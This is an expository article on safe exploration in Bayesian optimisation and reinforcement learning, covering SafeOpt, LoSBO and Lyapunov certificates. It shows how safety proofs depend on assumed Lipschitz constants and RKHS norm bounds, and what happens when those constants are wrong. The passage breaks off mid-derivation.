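# Safety certificates that depend on unverifiable assumptions: what safe exploration shows about provable AI safety

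## What a conditional safety certificate is

A conditional safety certificate is a proof or computed bound showing that a system is safe if certain stated premises are true. These certificates matter most for machines that have to learn by trial when some trials would break them. Researchers call this kind of learning safe exploration. The machine learns about an unknown system while trying only actions that meet a safety constraint.

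Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a small four-rotor drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, while it flew. Two numbers, the controller's gains, determine how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from a target and to its own speed. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the researchers scored the flight. They could not calculate the best gains because they had no model of the manufacturer's on-board controller or of the delays in the system. They searched a grid of 10,000 pairs of gains, which deliberately included positive values that certainly lead to crashes. The starting pair, −0.4 and −0.4, flew badly but stably, and lowering the gains any further made the controller unstable. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with 0.1 and 0.1, where its model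 was least certain, and that controller is also unstable. The team instead used SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings it has already certified. In 30 flights, it never tried a pair that scored below the safety threshold.

### The safe exploration problem

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt and stated the problem in general form. There is a set D of possible inputs (for the drone, pairs of gains) and a function f that gives the true score f(x) of each input x. Nobody knows f. At step t the algorithm picks an input x_t and receives a noisy measurement

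y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t,

where ε_t is the noise. The operator fixes a threshold h, and the demand is that f(x_t) ≥ h at every step, including all the trials on the way to the best input. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, distinguish this from constrained optimisation, where only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint and the search may violate it. The stricter demand also rules out a warm-up period. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out, whoever runs the algorithm has to set all its parameters correctly before the first trial, since a trial made to tune them could itself be the one that does the damage.

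The score is a stand-in for what the operator cares about. To keep the drone from crashing, Berkenkamp and colleagues required a minimum score, because unstable controllers typically score much lower if the flight lasts long enough. Someone chooses this substitute before any proof begins, and no proof about f shows that the choice is right.

Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about f. If the score at one setting carried no information about the score at the next, the closest neighbour of a safe setting could crash the drone. The proof therefore needs a regularity premise, which limits how fast or how irregularly an unknown function can vary. SafeOpt has two, one about a Lipschitz constant and one about an RKHS norm. The first flight also has to be justified, so the operator supplies a starting set S₀ of inputs already known to be safe.

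### Measuring irregularity

The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how much a function's value can change per unit of distance between inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance. Suppose L is 10 points of score per unit of gain, and the drone scores exactly 5 at some setting. Then the score at a setting 0.15 away lies between 3.5 and 6.5. If the threshold h is 3, that second setting is safe, and nobody has had to fly it.

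The other premise takes more machinery, beginning with the Gaussian process. This is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every input. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that tells the model how strongly the values at two inputs are related. With the usual kernels the relation fades as the inputs move apart, and a parameter called the length-scale sets how quickly. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel, a common type, and set its length-scale to 0.05 by hand, to express their expectation that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain leads to very different performance. Under that kernel the correlation between the scores of two settings is

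(1 + √3·r) · exp(−√3·r), with r = distance / 0.05.

This works out at 0.95 for settings 0.01 apart, 0.48 at 0.05 and less than 0.01 at 0.2.

Now let a Gaussian process with this kernel begin with an estimate of 0 everywhere and a standard deviation of 1, and let a single noise-free flight score 2. The model then gives the following:

| Distance from the flown setting | Estimate | Standard deviation |
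|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 0.2, the flight provides almost no information about f. The standard deviations in the right-hand column depend only on the kernel and the distance. If the flight had scored 20 instead of 2, the estimates would be ten times larger, but the standard deviations would be the same. The model's uncertainty therefore depends on the researcher's assumption about how quickly f varies, and cannot serve as an independent check on that assumption.

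Every kernel also defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. Roughly, these are the functions one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred on different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm, written ‖f‖, measures the size and irregularity of a function relative to that kernel. For a finite sum f = Σ αₙ k(·, xₙ), its square is

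‖f‖² = Σₙ Σₘ αₙ αₘ k(xₙ, xₘ).

Doubling a function doubles its norm, and abrupt changes increase it steeply. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way of fitting exact data in such a space as finding the smoothest function that passes through the points, meaning the one with the smallest norm.

A function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another must have a norm of at least √(2 / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the kernel's correlation between the two settings. With the drone's kernel, a fall from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.05 needs a norm of at least 1.97. The same fall over 0.01 needs at least 6.47, whereas a function that equals 1 at both of those closer settings can have a norm as low as 1.01. The required norm also depends on the kernel. If the length-scale increases from 0.05 to 0.5, the fall over 0.05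 needs a norm of at least 12.2 instead of 1.97. An assumed upper bound of B = 10 would allow that fall under the first kernel and rule it out under the second, so the bound is meaningful only once the kernel is fixed.

SafeOpt needs such a B because the norm turns the model's standard deviation into a limit on its error. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, without noise, the standard deviation equals the largest possible error for a function of norm 1.

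### Premises, derivation, conclusion

A conditional certificate has three parts: premises, a conclusion, and a derivation of the conclusion from the premises. The main theorem of Sui and colleagues is an example. Its premises are that f has Lipschitz constant L, that the squared RKHS norm of f is at most B, that the noise averages out to zero and never exceeds a fixed size, and that the starting set is non-empty and contains only safe inputs. (Fiedler and colleagues, among others, use B for a bound on the norm itself.) The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every input the algorithm ever tries has f(x) ≥ h. The theorem also guarantees that the algorithm comes close to the best input it can safely reach. The derivation is pure mathematics.

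The derivation proves that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. Whether the premises hold depends on the drone. In the earlier example, the score is 5, the assumed L is 10 and the threshold is 3. A setting 0.15 away passes, because 5 − 10 × 0.15 = 3.5. But if the true L is 30, the score at that setting could be as low as 0.5. A reviewer or a computer could check every line of the calculation without finding an error, because the incorrect value of L was an input to the calculation.

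The failure probability δ does not cover a badly chosen B or L either. Fiedler and colleagues state that the probability refers to the process that generates the data, while f stays fixed. With δ = 0.01, the one per cent allows for runs in which unlucky noise misleads the model. Reading such a certificate as "99 per cent safe" is therefore a mistake unless the premises are stated too.

A certificate can also fail to apply because the software departs from the derivation. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues multiplied the model's standard deviation by a fixed factor of 2 instead of computing the factor as the theorem requires, and they dropped the Lipschitz constant to avoid tuning another parameter. Fiedler and colleagues write that fixed factors like this void the theoretical guarantee, and that they knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that had avoided such shortcuts.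 The 30 clean flights are evidence about that drone under those settings, but the theorem did not guarantee their safety.

### Which premises an engineer can check

Safe exploration has four kinds of premises: structural (f belongs to a certain class of functions), numerical (the value of B or L), starting (the inputs in S₀ are safe) and observational (the noise behaves as assumed). An engineer can check some of these much more fully than others.

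The starting premise is usually the easiest to establish, because the machine already runs on those settings. The drone had a stable pair of gains before the search began. Repeated flights measure the true score only up to some statistical error, though, so a starting score well above the threshold h is stronger evidence of safety than one just above it. The algorithm also needs some margin to certify new settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that if h had equalled the starting score, the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring setting.

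An engineer can also estimate the noise fairly well. Stenger and colleagues suggest running the initial setting several times before the search starts, which takes time but adds no new risk. However, noise may be larger at untried settings, and a handful of repetitions can easily miss a rare outlier. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) accepts any noise that one can simulate. The method still assumes that f lies in the kernel's RKHS with a known norm, so it loosens the noise assumption, which was already among the more manageable ones.

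The structural premise, that the function belongs to the RKHS, is harder to assess. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call it harmless in most cases. The longer paper from 2024 is more cautious, because a function can fall outside the space if the length-scale is wrong, even when the kernel family is right. But Sui and colleagues note in a footnote that on a finite set of inputs, membership is automatic for any universal kernel, meaning one that can approximate every continuous function. The drone's grid is finite and its Matérn kernel is universal, so every possible score function on those 10,000 pairs qualifies, including one that puts a crash right beside the best setting. Only the number B rules any of these functions out.

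The remaining premises are numerical, and L and B need separate treatment. L has a plain physical meaning, a number of points of score per unit of gain, and Fiedler and colleagues say that an engineer can derive it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues are more cautious and call finding such a bound "not trivial". Estimating L by experiment on the machine itself doesn't solve the problem under hard safety constraints, because the experiments would already have to be safe.

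There is currently no comparable route for B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical characterisations of the RKHS norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a concrete upper bound, except in trivial cases. Measurements do not supply one either, because they give only a lower bound on the norm, as in the two-point example. Choosing an enormous B to be on the safe side tends to produce a vacuous certificate, one that permits nothing useful, because the error bounds become so wide that the algorithm stops exploring. It is also unclear what would count as enormous for a given machine. Stenger and colleagues, who later surveyed 110 hardware studies of this family of optimisers, report that the valid bounds still rely on a known or estimated norm and on the right kernel,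 and that most practical applications of safe optimisation fix the multiplier at a constant such as 2 or 3.

SafeOpt's guarantee thus depends on a number that its users cannot check. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should depend only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect to what they already know about their field, a standard that is hard to meet even for a drone with two gains.

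Every safety certificate needs premises. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with systems that choose whole sequences of actions, states that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. The proofs in proposals for "provably safe" general AI also depend on premises, chiefly a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its environment. For the drone, the premise that nobody could check was a single number about a function of two variables. For general AI, the question is whether anyone could check a premise about the world in which the system acts, and how useful the proof is if nobody can.

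## How a smoothness assumption becomes a safety certificate

One measurement can show that an untried setting is safe if the operator knows how far off the measurement can be and how fast the score can change from one setting to the next. Fiedler and colleagues based an algorithm on this fact, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). Bayesian optimisation searches for a function's best input using a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process. LoSBO's proof is short and has the same structure as SafeOpt's.

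### From one measurement to the next setting

Suppose the operator has tried a setting x and measured a score y. LoSBO certifies another setting x′ if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is an upper limit on the size of the noise and the other symbols are as before. The rule works because of the following three lines.

| Step | Premise it uses |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ y − E | The noise never exceeds E |
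| f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) | L is a valid Lipschitz constant for f |
| f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h | None beyond the two above |

Induction extends this to the whole run. The starting set is assumed to contain only safe settings. If every setting certified so far is safe, the next measurement can add only safe ones. LoSBO never tries anything outside the certified set, so it never tries an unsafe setting. If the premises are true, this conclusion always holds, with no failure probability δ. Fiedler and colleagues note that people in control and robotics often prefer deterministic guarantees like this one.

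Suppose the threshold is h = 0 and a setting has a noise-free score of 1. With L = 2, a setting 0.5 away passes, because 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. With L = 2.1, the result is −0.05, so LoSBO will not try it. The machine and the measurement are the same in both cases, so the five per cent change in the assumed value of L alone determines whether the trial takes place.

Rearranging the rule shows that each measurement certifies every setting within a radius of (y − E − h) / L. Noise can lower the numerator by up to 2E, because the reading may be E too low and the rule then subtracts another E. If E = 0.1 and L = 2, the setting with a true score of 1 can give a reading anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, so the certified radius is between 0.4 and 0.5. Repeating the measurement helps only if it gives a higher reading. The operator cannot rely on averaging to remove the error, because the noise premise allows an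 instrument that reads 0.09 too high every time.

The radius shrinks to zero as the true score approaches the threshold. On a line of settings, LoSBO therefore cannot jump over an unsafe stretch to a better region beyond it. A radius long enough to reach the far side would also cover the unsafe stretch, which the proof rules out. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set by starting from S₀ and repeatedly adding every setting that L certifies as safe, given scores known to within an error ε. No algorithm with that precision can establish that a setting outside this set is safe, so they aim for the best reachable setting rather than the best one overall.

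LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process, but uses it only to choose among settings already certified as safe. A poor kernel or confidence multiplier may therefore waste trials, but it cannot make one unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the proof also holds when noise limits vary with time and setting, and that any known cap on how far the score can fall over a given distance can replace L · d. However, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a good setting. They suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some pathological functions, although they found none in their experiments.

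### SafeOpt's intervals

SafeOpt estimates the score at each setting from all the data so far, where LoSBO takes a single reading. At step t it computes the interval

μ(x) ± β_t · σ(x),

where μ(x) is the Gaussian process's estimate, σ(x) is its standard deviation and β_t is the confidence multiplier. It keeps only the overlap of all the intervals it has computed for that setting, so the bounds can tighten but never loosen. Write ℓ_t(x) for the lower end of what remains and u_t(x) for the upper end. A new setting x′ enters the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies

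ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is LoSBO's rule with ℓ_t(x) in place of y − E, and the same induction shows that it is safe as long as f(x) really is at least ℓ_t(x). That condition depends on β_t. The formula now most common in analyses of SafeOpt comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*:

β_t = B + R · √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B covers the error of up to ‖f‖ · σ(x) that remains even without noise, and the square-root term covers the noise. R limits how often large measurement errors occur, and noise that averages to zero and never exceeds R in size stays within this limit. The quantity γ is the maximum information gain, the most that a given number of measurements could reveal about f under the chosen kernel. It depends on the kernel and the available settings but not on the scores, and it grows with the number of measurements. For the drone's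 two gains and its Matérn kernel, the standard upper bound on γ grows roughly as t^(2/3) · ln t, while for the smoother squared exponential kernel it grows only as (ln t)³.

With B = 10, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 10 + 4.6 = 14.6. Cutting δ to 0.0001 raises it to 15.5, while doubling B raises it to 24.6. Making the certificate's failure probability a hundred times smaller therefore affects the search only about as much as raising B from 10 to 10.9.

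Sui and colleagues originally used a much larger multiplier. With B as a bound on the norm itself, it is

√(2B² + 300 · γ_t · ln³(t/δ)).

Suppose an operator has measured a starting setting 24 times, under the same premises as before. The model estimates a score of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 0 and L is 2. The newer formula gives a lower bound of 5 − 14.6 × 0.2 = 2.08, which certifies everything within a distance of 1.04. The original formula's multiplier at step 25 is about 848, which gives a lower bound of about −165. SafeOpt can then use only the starting premise that the score is at least 0, which certifies nothing new. This helps explain why implementers replaced the formula with a constant such as 2.

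Fiedler and colleagues advocate a sharper multiplier that is practical to compute. It replaces γ with a quantity calculated from the settings actually tried, but its first term is still B. They call SafeOpt with this multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt.

Sui and colleagues also describe a variant of SafeOpt that does not use L. It certifies x′ when the lower bound ℓ_t(x′) reaches the threshold, and the drone experiment used this variant. Every extension of the safe set then depends on B. In the earlier example of a single noise-free flight with a score of 2, the model estimated 1.90 at a distance of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Without noise, the lower bound is the estimate minus B standard deviations. With a threshold of 0, the variant certifies the neighbouring setting if B = 5, which gives a lower bound of 0.35, but not if B = 10, which gives −1.20.

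The two constants are also related. The norm needed for a fall from 1 to −1 was one case of a general limit that Chowdhury and Gopalan point out. For a kernel with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ between the two inputs, it is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2(1 − ρ)).

For the drone's kernel, this is at most 34.6 · ‖f‖ per unit of distance, so B = 10 implies a Lipschitz constant of 346. An operator who knew B could therefore calculate an L, though perhaps one much larger than necessary. Knowing L isn't enough to calculate a B, because a function with one sharp corner can have a small Lipschitz constant but no finite norm under this kernel.

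### Choosing among certified settings

SafeOpt may try any setting in the safe set, but it chooses from two groups that are more useful to test. The maximizers are settings that might still be the best, because the upper end of their interval is at least as high as every certified setting's lower end. The expanders are settings where a good result could enlarge the safe set, because u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ still outside it. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval across both groups.

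The expanders matter because SafeOpt may have to test mediocre settings before it can certify a good one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. They used 100 random functions on a 50-by-50 grid, with 100 starting points for each. The simpler rule sometimes ignored low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum, so SafeOpt found better settings on average. Both rules tried only certified settings, which very rarely scored below the threshold.

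Sui and colleagues' theorem also guarantees that the search will find a setting within ε of the best reachable one after a finite number of trials, but that number is too large to be of much practical use. With 100 reachable settings, ε = 1 and the other numbers from the example above, the formula gives more than four billion trials, whereas the drone made 30 flights. The safety guarantee applies from the first trial, and in practice the search finds better settings far sooner than the theorem guarantees.

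### One bound for every query

The safety argument needs the intervals to be correct everywhere and at every step. In symbols, the following has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

ℓ_t(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u_t(x) for all inputs x and all steps t.

Such a bound is uniform over inputs and time. A weaker bound might only cap the failure probability of each separate interval at one per cent. On the drone's grid of 10,000 settings, that would allow an average of up to 100 wrong intervals at every step. SafeOpt would be especially likely to act on the dangerous ones, because an interval that lies too high makes an unsafe setting look safe.

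A uniform bound covers all these possible errors together. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval is correct throughout the run, and the induction then holds without any further probabilistic argument. The operator can therefore choose any query in the safe set, whether based on earlier results, a different search rule or a hunch, and can stop at any time, without raising the bound δ on the failure probability.

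Statistical guarantees usually no longer hold when an algorithm chooses each input based on past data. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove an inequality that does hold in this case and limits the accumulated effect of the noise at all steps simultaneously. It assumes that, given the whole history, the next error averages zero and is rarely large. A sensor that begins to drift after a few hard landings would violate this assumption.

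The queries can be chosen freely, but the kernel, B and f must stay fixed. If the drone's battery weakens during the search, the early flights describe a different function from the later ones. Fiedler and colleagues observe that practitioners often re-tune the kernel's parameters as data come in, and that theoretical guarantees for this are emerging only slowly.

Chowdhury and Gopalan's guarantee assumes outright that ‖f‖ ≤ B. It does not require f to be a random draw from a Gaussian process or any other prior, and they describe the Gaussian process as "only an aid to algorithm design".

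### A certificate for a moving system

Each drone trial began afresh, so the operator could judge a pair of gains by a single score. For a car or a pendulum, the next state depends on the current one, and an action that is harmless in one state may be disastrous in another. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) developed a certificate for such systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience which action to take in each state, and the rule it follows is its policy, π. The unknown function f now gives the next state f(x, u) when the system takes action u in state x.

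A policy is safe in their sense if the system stays inside a region of attraction. From any state in that region, the system never leaves it and eventually settles at a chosen goal, such as a pendulum standing upright. To prove that a region has this property, the researchers use a Lyapunov function v. It assigns 0 to the goal and a positive number to every other state, rather like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. The condition is

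v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state x other than the goal with v(x) ≤ c. If each step takes the system downhill, it can never climb past height c, and for Lipschitz continuous dynamics it converges to the goal. A one-step test thus settles a question about the whole future. Energy is often a good candidate for v in mechanical systems.

The test is hard to carry out because f is unknown and there are infinitely many states to check. The proof uses the constants to deal with both problems.

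A Gaussian process gives an estimate μ of the next state and a bound βσ on its error. An error of that size can change v by at most L_v · βσ, where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, so the highest plausible value of v after the step is v(μ) + L_v · βσ. As in SafeOpt, β depends on a norm bound B. Here B covers only the difference between the real dynamics and an existing physical model, so a smaller B can hold if the physical model is good.

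To cover infinitely many states, the algorithm checks a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. (Distance here means the sum of the differences in each coordinate.) Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the action by at most L_π · τ, and the state and action together by at most (1 + L_π) · τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f times that amount, and its v-value by at most L_v times more. The v-value of the current state also changes, by at most L_v · τ. Adding these up gives the margin by which v has to fall at every grid point:

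(L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v) · τ.

Not all of these constants are equally hard to establish.

| Constant | What it limits | How the designer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| L_v | Change in v per unit of state | Calculates it, having chosen v |
| L_π | Change in action per unit of state | Calculates a cautious value from the policy |
| L_f | Change in the next state per unit of state and action | Assumes it, or derives it from the physical model, the kernel and B |
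| B | Norm of the part of f that the physical model misses | Assumes it |

For example, let L_v = 1, L_π = 2, L_f = 1 and τ = 0.01. The required margin is 0.04. If the upper bound shows v falling by at least 0.05 at every grid point, the policy passes. But if the true L_f is 2, the margin should have been 0.07. v could then rise by as much as 0.02 between grid points, so the proof that v always falls fails even though every grid point passed. A finer grid would restore the proof only if the designer knew that L_f was wrong.

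Finer grids also take more computation. With τ = 0.01, covering a unit square takes about 10,000 points, and covering a unit cube in twelve dimensions takes about 2 × 10³³. Describing a rigid drone's position, orientation and motion takes twelve variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that grid size is an obstacle and suggest adapting the grid to the system.

Very close to the goal, v is smaller than the margin, so it cannot fall by enough, however much data is collected. The proof therefore assumes an initial policy that is stable in a small region around the goal, and sets the initial intervals so that this policy passes the test there. The system must also be deterministic, and the algorithm must be able to observe its full state.

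The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop it from falling once it tilts past a certain angle. Their physical model understated the mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. But they had set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. They state that this gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, not for all states jointly. The theorem needs the joint guarantee, because a single uphill step within the region breaks the argument. The experiment therefore supports the method in a simulation whose true dynamics the researchers could inspect, but the certificate they had proved did not cover it.

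### Known constants in the papers of 2026

Newer algorithms use different models and search methods but still rely on assumed constants. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the expected cost of each learning episode for a robot with unknown dynamics. The algorithm draws many random versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it satisfies tightened limits in all of them. The proof assumes that the kernel and B are known, and the paper describes its assumptions as standard in the field. The confidence multiplier is again B plus a noise term, adapted from Chowdhury and Gopalan.

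In this algorithm, B also determines how many versions of the dynamics must be drawn for the proof to hold, because at least one has to lie close to the truth. For a system with one state variable and δ = 0.01, the paper's formula requires at least 32 versions if B = 2, 1.2 million if B = 5 and about 2 × 10²² if B = 10. These figures omit a term for how close the match has to be, which can only raise them. In practice, the researchers obtained safe policies with far fewer versions. They also have to assume that some policy is safe under every version of the dynamics that B initially allows, which becomes harder to meet as B grows. An operator who picks a large B out of caution may find that no acceptable starting policy exists.

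Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, avoid the norm bound. They consider a planetary rover whose actions move it around a map in known ways, but the safety of each location is not known in advance. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes much less computation to update. It certifies a location with SafeOpt's rule, a lower bound minus L times the distance, and checks that the rover can reach the location and return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe location.

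The proof assumes that L is known, and Murali and colleagues call Lipschitz assumptions "very common" in control and safe learning. Their algorithm uses L both to extend the safe set and to bound the error from averaging over neighbours, which can be as large as L times the averaging radius. With L = 2 and a radius of 0.1, the interval must allow for an error of 0.2 however many measurements the rover takes. On real Martian terrain data, CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe locations as a Gaussian process method, with no violations. The researchers consider their assumption milder than a norm bound, partly because a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data, but the rover still needs a value for L before its first move.

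## What happens when the assumed constant is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues tested how SafeOpt behaves when one number in its proof is wrong. They used artificial functions because nobody knows the norm of a real drone's score function. Each function had a single input between 0 and 1 and an RKHS norm of exactly 10, and they gave SafeOpt the kernel that had generated it. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that only some inputs were safe. To obtain L, they found the steepest slope on a fine grid and added 10 per cent. SafeOpt therefore had correct values for everything except the number they varied.

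They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one of these functions, with fresh noise each time. With the customary fixed multiplier β = 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 runs. When they computed β from the true norm with δ = 0.01, it tried none in any run. When they computed β from an assumed norm of 2.5, it tried at least one in 1,338 runs, whereas a valid certificate would allow about 100 such runs.

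The researchers picked this function because it produced many violations. They defend the choice by arguing that a safety guarantee must hold for every function that meets its premises. One counterexample is enough to refute the guarantee, but 2,862 in 10,000 is not a typical user's risk. Their results for 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each, give a better idea of that risk.

| Algorithm and setting | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
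|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, β computed with B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, β computed with B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, β computed with B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the model's top-rated input scores above the threshold, as a share of how far the best possible score is above it. The table's figures for the worst function are the 2,862 and 1,338 runs already given.

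With B = 2.5, the average violation rate across all 100 functions was 0.859 per cent, below the one per cent that δ allows. But the theorem's 99 per cent guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst function the failure rate was more than thirteen times the stated limit. Anyone who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the certificate was sound. An operator with a single machine cannot know whether its score function resembles the average one or the worst one.

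With the true norm, there were no violations in a million runs, although δ allowed up to 10,000. The proof is conservative even when all its premises hold, and this slack offsets some of the error when B is too low.

### How often the intervals miss the function

Fiedler and colleagues also tested the intervals without SafeOpt. For each of 100 functions of norm 10, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 random measurements. They fitted a Gaussian process with the right kernel and noise level, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the estimate everywhere. On average it strayed outside in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. (The journal version gives the range of inputs as 0 to 1. An earlier preprint gives it as −2 to 2, which would be a harsher test, because the measurements cover only 0 to 1.)

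The spread matters more than the average here, because the intervals almost always held for many functions but failed most of the time for a substantial minority. If they had failed on every data set for some functions and on none for the rest, an average of 2,727 would have come with a standard deviation of about 4,450, the largest possible. The observed standard deviation is 87 per cent of that, which means that about three quarters of the variance in outcome came from the choice of function and a quarter from the random data. New measurements from the same machine would therefore do little to reduce the risk, because intervals that failed once would probably fail again.

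A missed interval does no harm unless it leads SafeOpt to an unsafe input. This is one reason violations are rarer than missed intervals.

### A convenient number in the code

Fiedler and colleagues list several published implementations that, like the drone's, replaced the proven multiplier with a constant. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) also used 2, for safe exploration in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Helwa, Heins and Schoellig (2019) used 3 in a tracking controller, as did Baumann and colleagues (2021) in GoSafe, a robot-learning algorithm. Sukhija and colleagues used 4 in an extension of GoSafe.

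The proof does not support β = 2 for the test functions, which had a norm of 10. The proven multiplier is always larger than B, so β = 2 could be valid only for a function whose norm is below 2. The value can look reasonable because two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of a normal distribution, but that percentage applies to one input at a time, and SafeOpt needs all its intervals to hold at once.

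This failure can occur even when every assumption about the machine is true. It is also the easiest to catch, since anyone can compare the code with the theorem. Fiedler and colleagues accept that fixed multipliers have worked in practice, but describe the result as "cautious" behaviour rather than a safety guarantee.

### A constant that is too low

Computing the multiplier instead of fixing it requires a value for B, the assumed norm, and that value can be wrong too. The code that produced the 1,338 violations followed the theorem exactly, with B set to 2.5. The resulting multiplier always exceeds 2.5, so this setting was more cautious than the customary β = 2, but it was still unsafe because the true norm was four times as large as B.

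Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, found the same problem with a different kernel and different tasks. When they ran SafeOpt with B = 1 on a synthetic function with a norm of 5, it tried unsafe inputs. They also tested it on simulated robots. They trained control policies in one version of each simulation, then altered the simulation, for example by adding wind to a moon-landing task. SafeOpt had to improve the policies by adding a constant correction to their actions. With a small assumed norm, it frequently violated the safety threshold, which in the landing task meant that the spacecraft crashed.

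Comparing the code with the theorem would not reveal this failure.

### A constant that is too high

Overestimating B keeps the certificate valid but can make it cover too little to be useful. With B = 20, twice the true norm, 68 per cent of the runs did not start, because SafeOpt could not certify anything new. Tokmak and colleagues ran SafeOpt with B = 25 on their function of norm 5, and it did not find the optimum in the iterations allowed. In most of their robot simulations, a large norm made the search too cautious or stopped it early.

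Even with the correct value (B = 10), 30 per cent of the runs did not start, and final performance was about six percentage points lower than with β = 2.

Users are therefore under pressure to choose an optimistic constant. Suppose a laboratory tunes ten machines whose score functions resemble the 100 test functions. With the true norm, it should expect about three of the ten searches not to start. With β = 2, nearly all of them start and find better settings, and the laboratory has a two-in-three chance of seeing no violation in any of the ten (0.9605¹⁰ ≈ 0.67). It would notice stalled searches within days, but may not see a violation for years. A user who lowers B until a stalled search proceeds is choosing B for performance, but the proof holds only if B is a true bound on the norm.

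Assuming a small norm doesn't always help the search, either. Two of the simulated robots in Tokmak and colleagues' tests needed corrections to six and eight action variables, respectively. SafeOpt works on a grid, which had to be very coarse with that many variables. Neighbouring settings were too far apart to certify as safe, so SafeOpt hardly explored even with a small norm.

### How far below the threshold a certified setting can fall

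A certificate loses its value gradually as the error in the assumed constant grows, because the size of the possible violation depends on the size of the error, in a way that can be worked out from the safety rules.

Let the true Lipschitz constant be L′, which is larger than the assumed L. LoSBO certifies a setting x′ at distance d from a measured setting x if y − E − L · d ≥ h. The true score then satisfies

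f(x′) ≥ y − E − L′ · d = (y − E − L · d) − (L′ − L) · d ≥ h − (L′ − L) · d.

A certified setting can therefore fall below the threshold by at most (L′ − L) · d. The shortfall does not accumulate over the search, because each certification starts from an actual measurement. However, it grows with the length of the step. The longest step that LoSBO can certify is (y − E − h) / L, so the worst shortfall is

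(L′/L − 1) · (y − E − h).

In the earlier drone example, with a score of 5, a threshold of 3 and an assumed L of 10, the longest step allowed is 0.2. If the true constant is 30, the score at that distance could be as low as −1, which is 4 points below the threshold. A setting with a higher score would allow a longer step, and the score could possibly drop further below the threshold.

A similar bound holds for the norm. Let the true norm be B′, which is larger than the assumed B. The noise term in β does not contain B, so the multiplier is too small by B′ − B. The version of SafeOpt used on the drone certifies a setting when μ(x) − β · σ(x) ≥ h. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true score then satisfies

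f(x) ≥ μ(x) − (β + B′ − B) · σ(x) ≥ h − (B′ − B) · σ(x).

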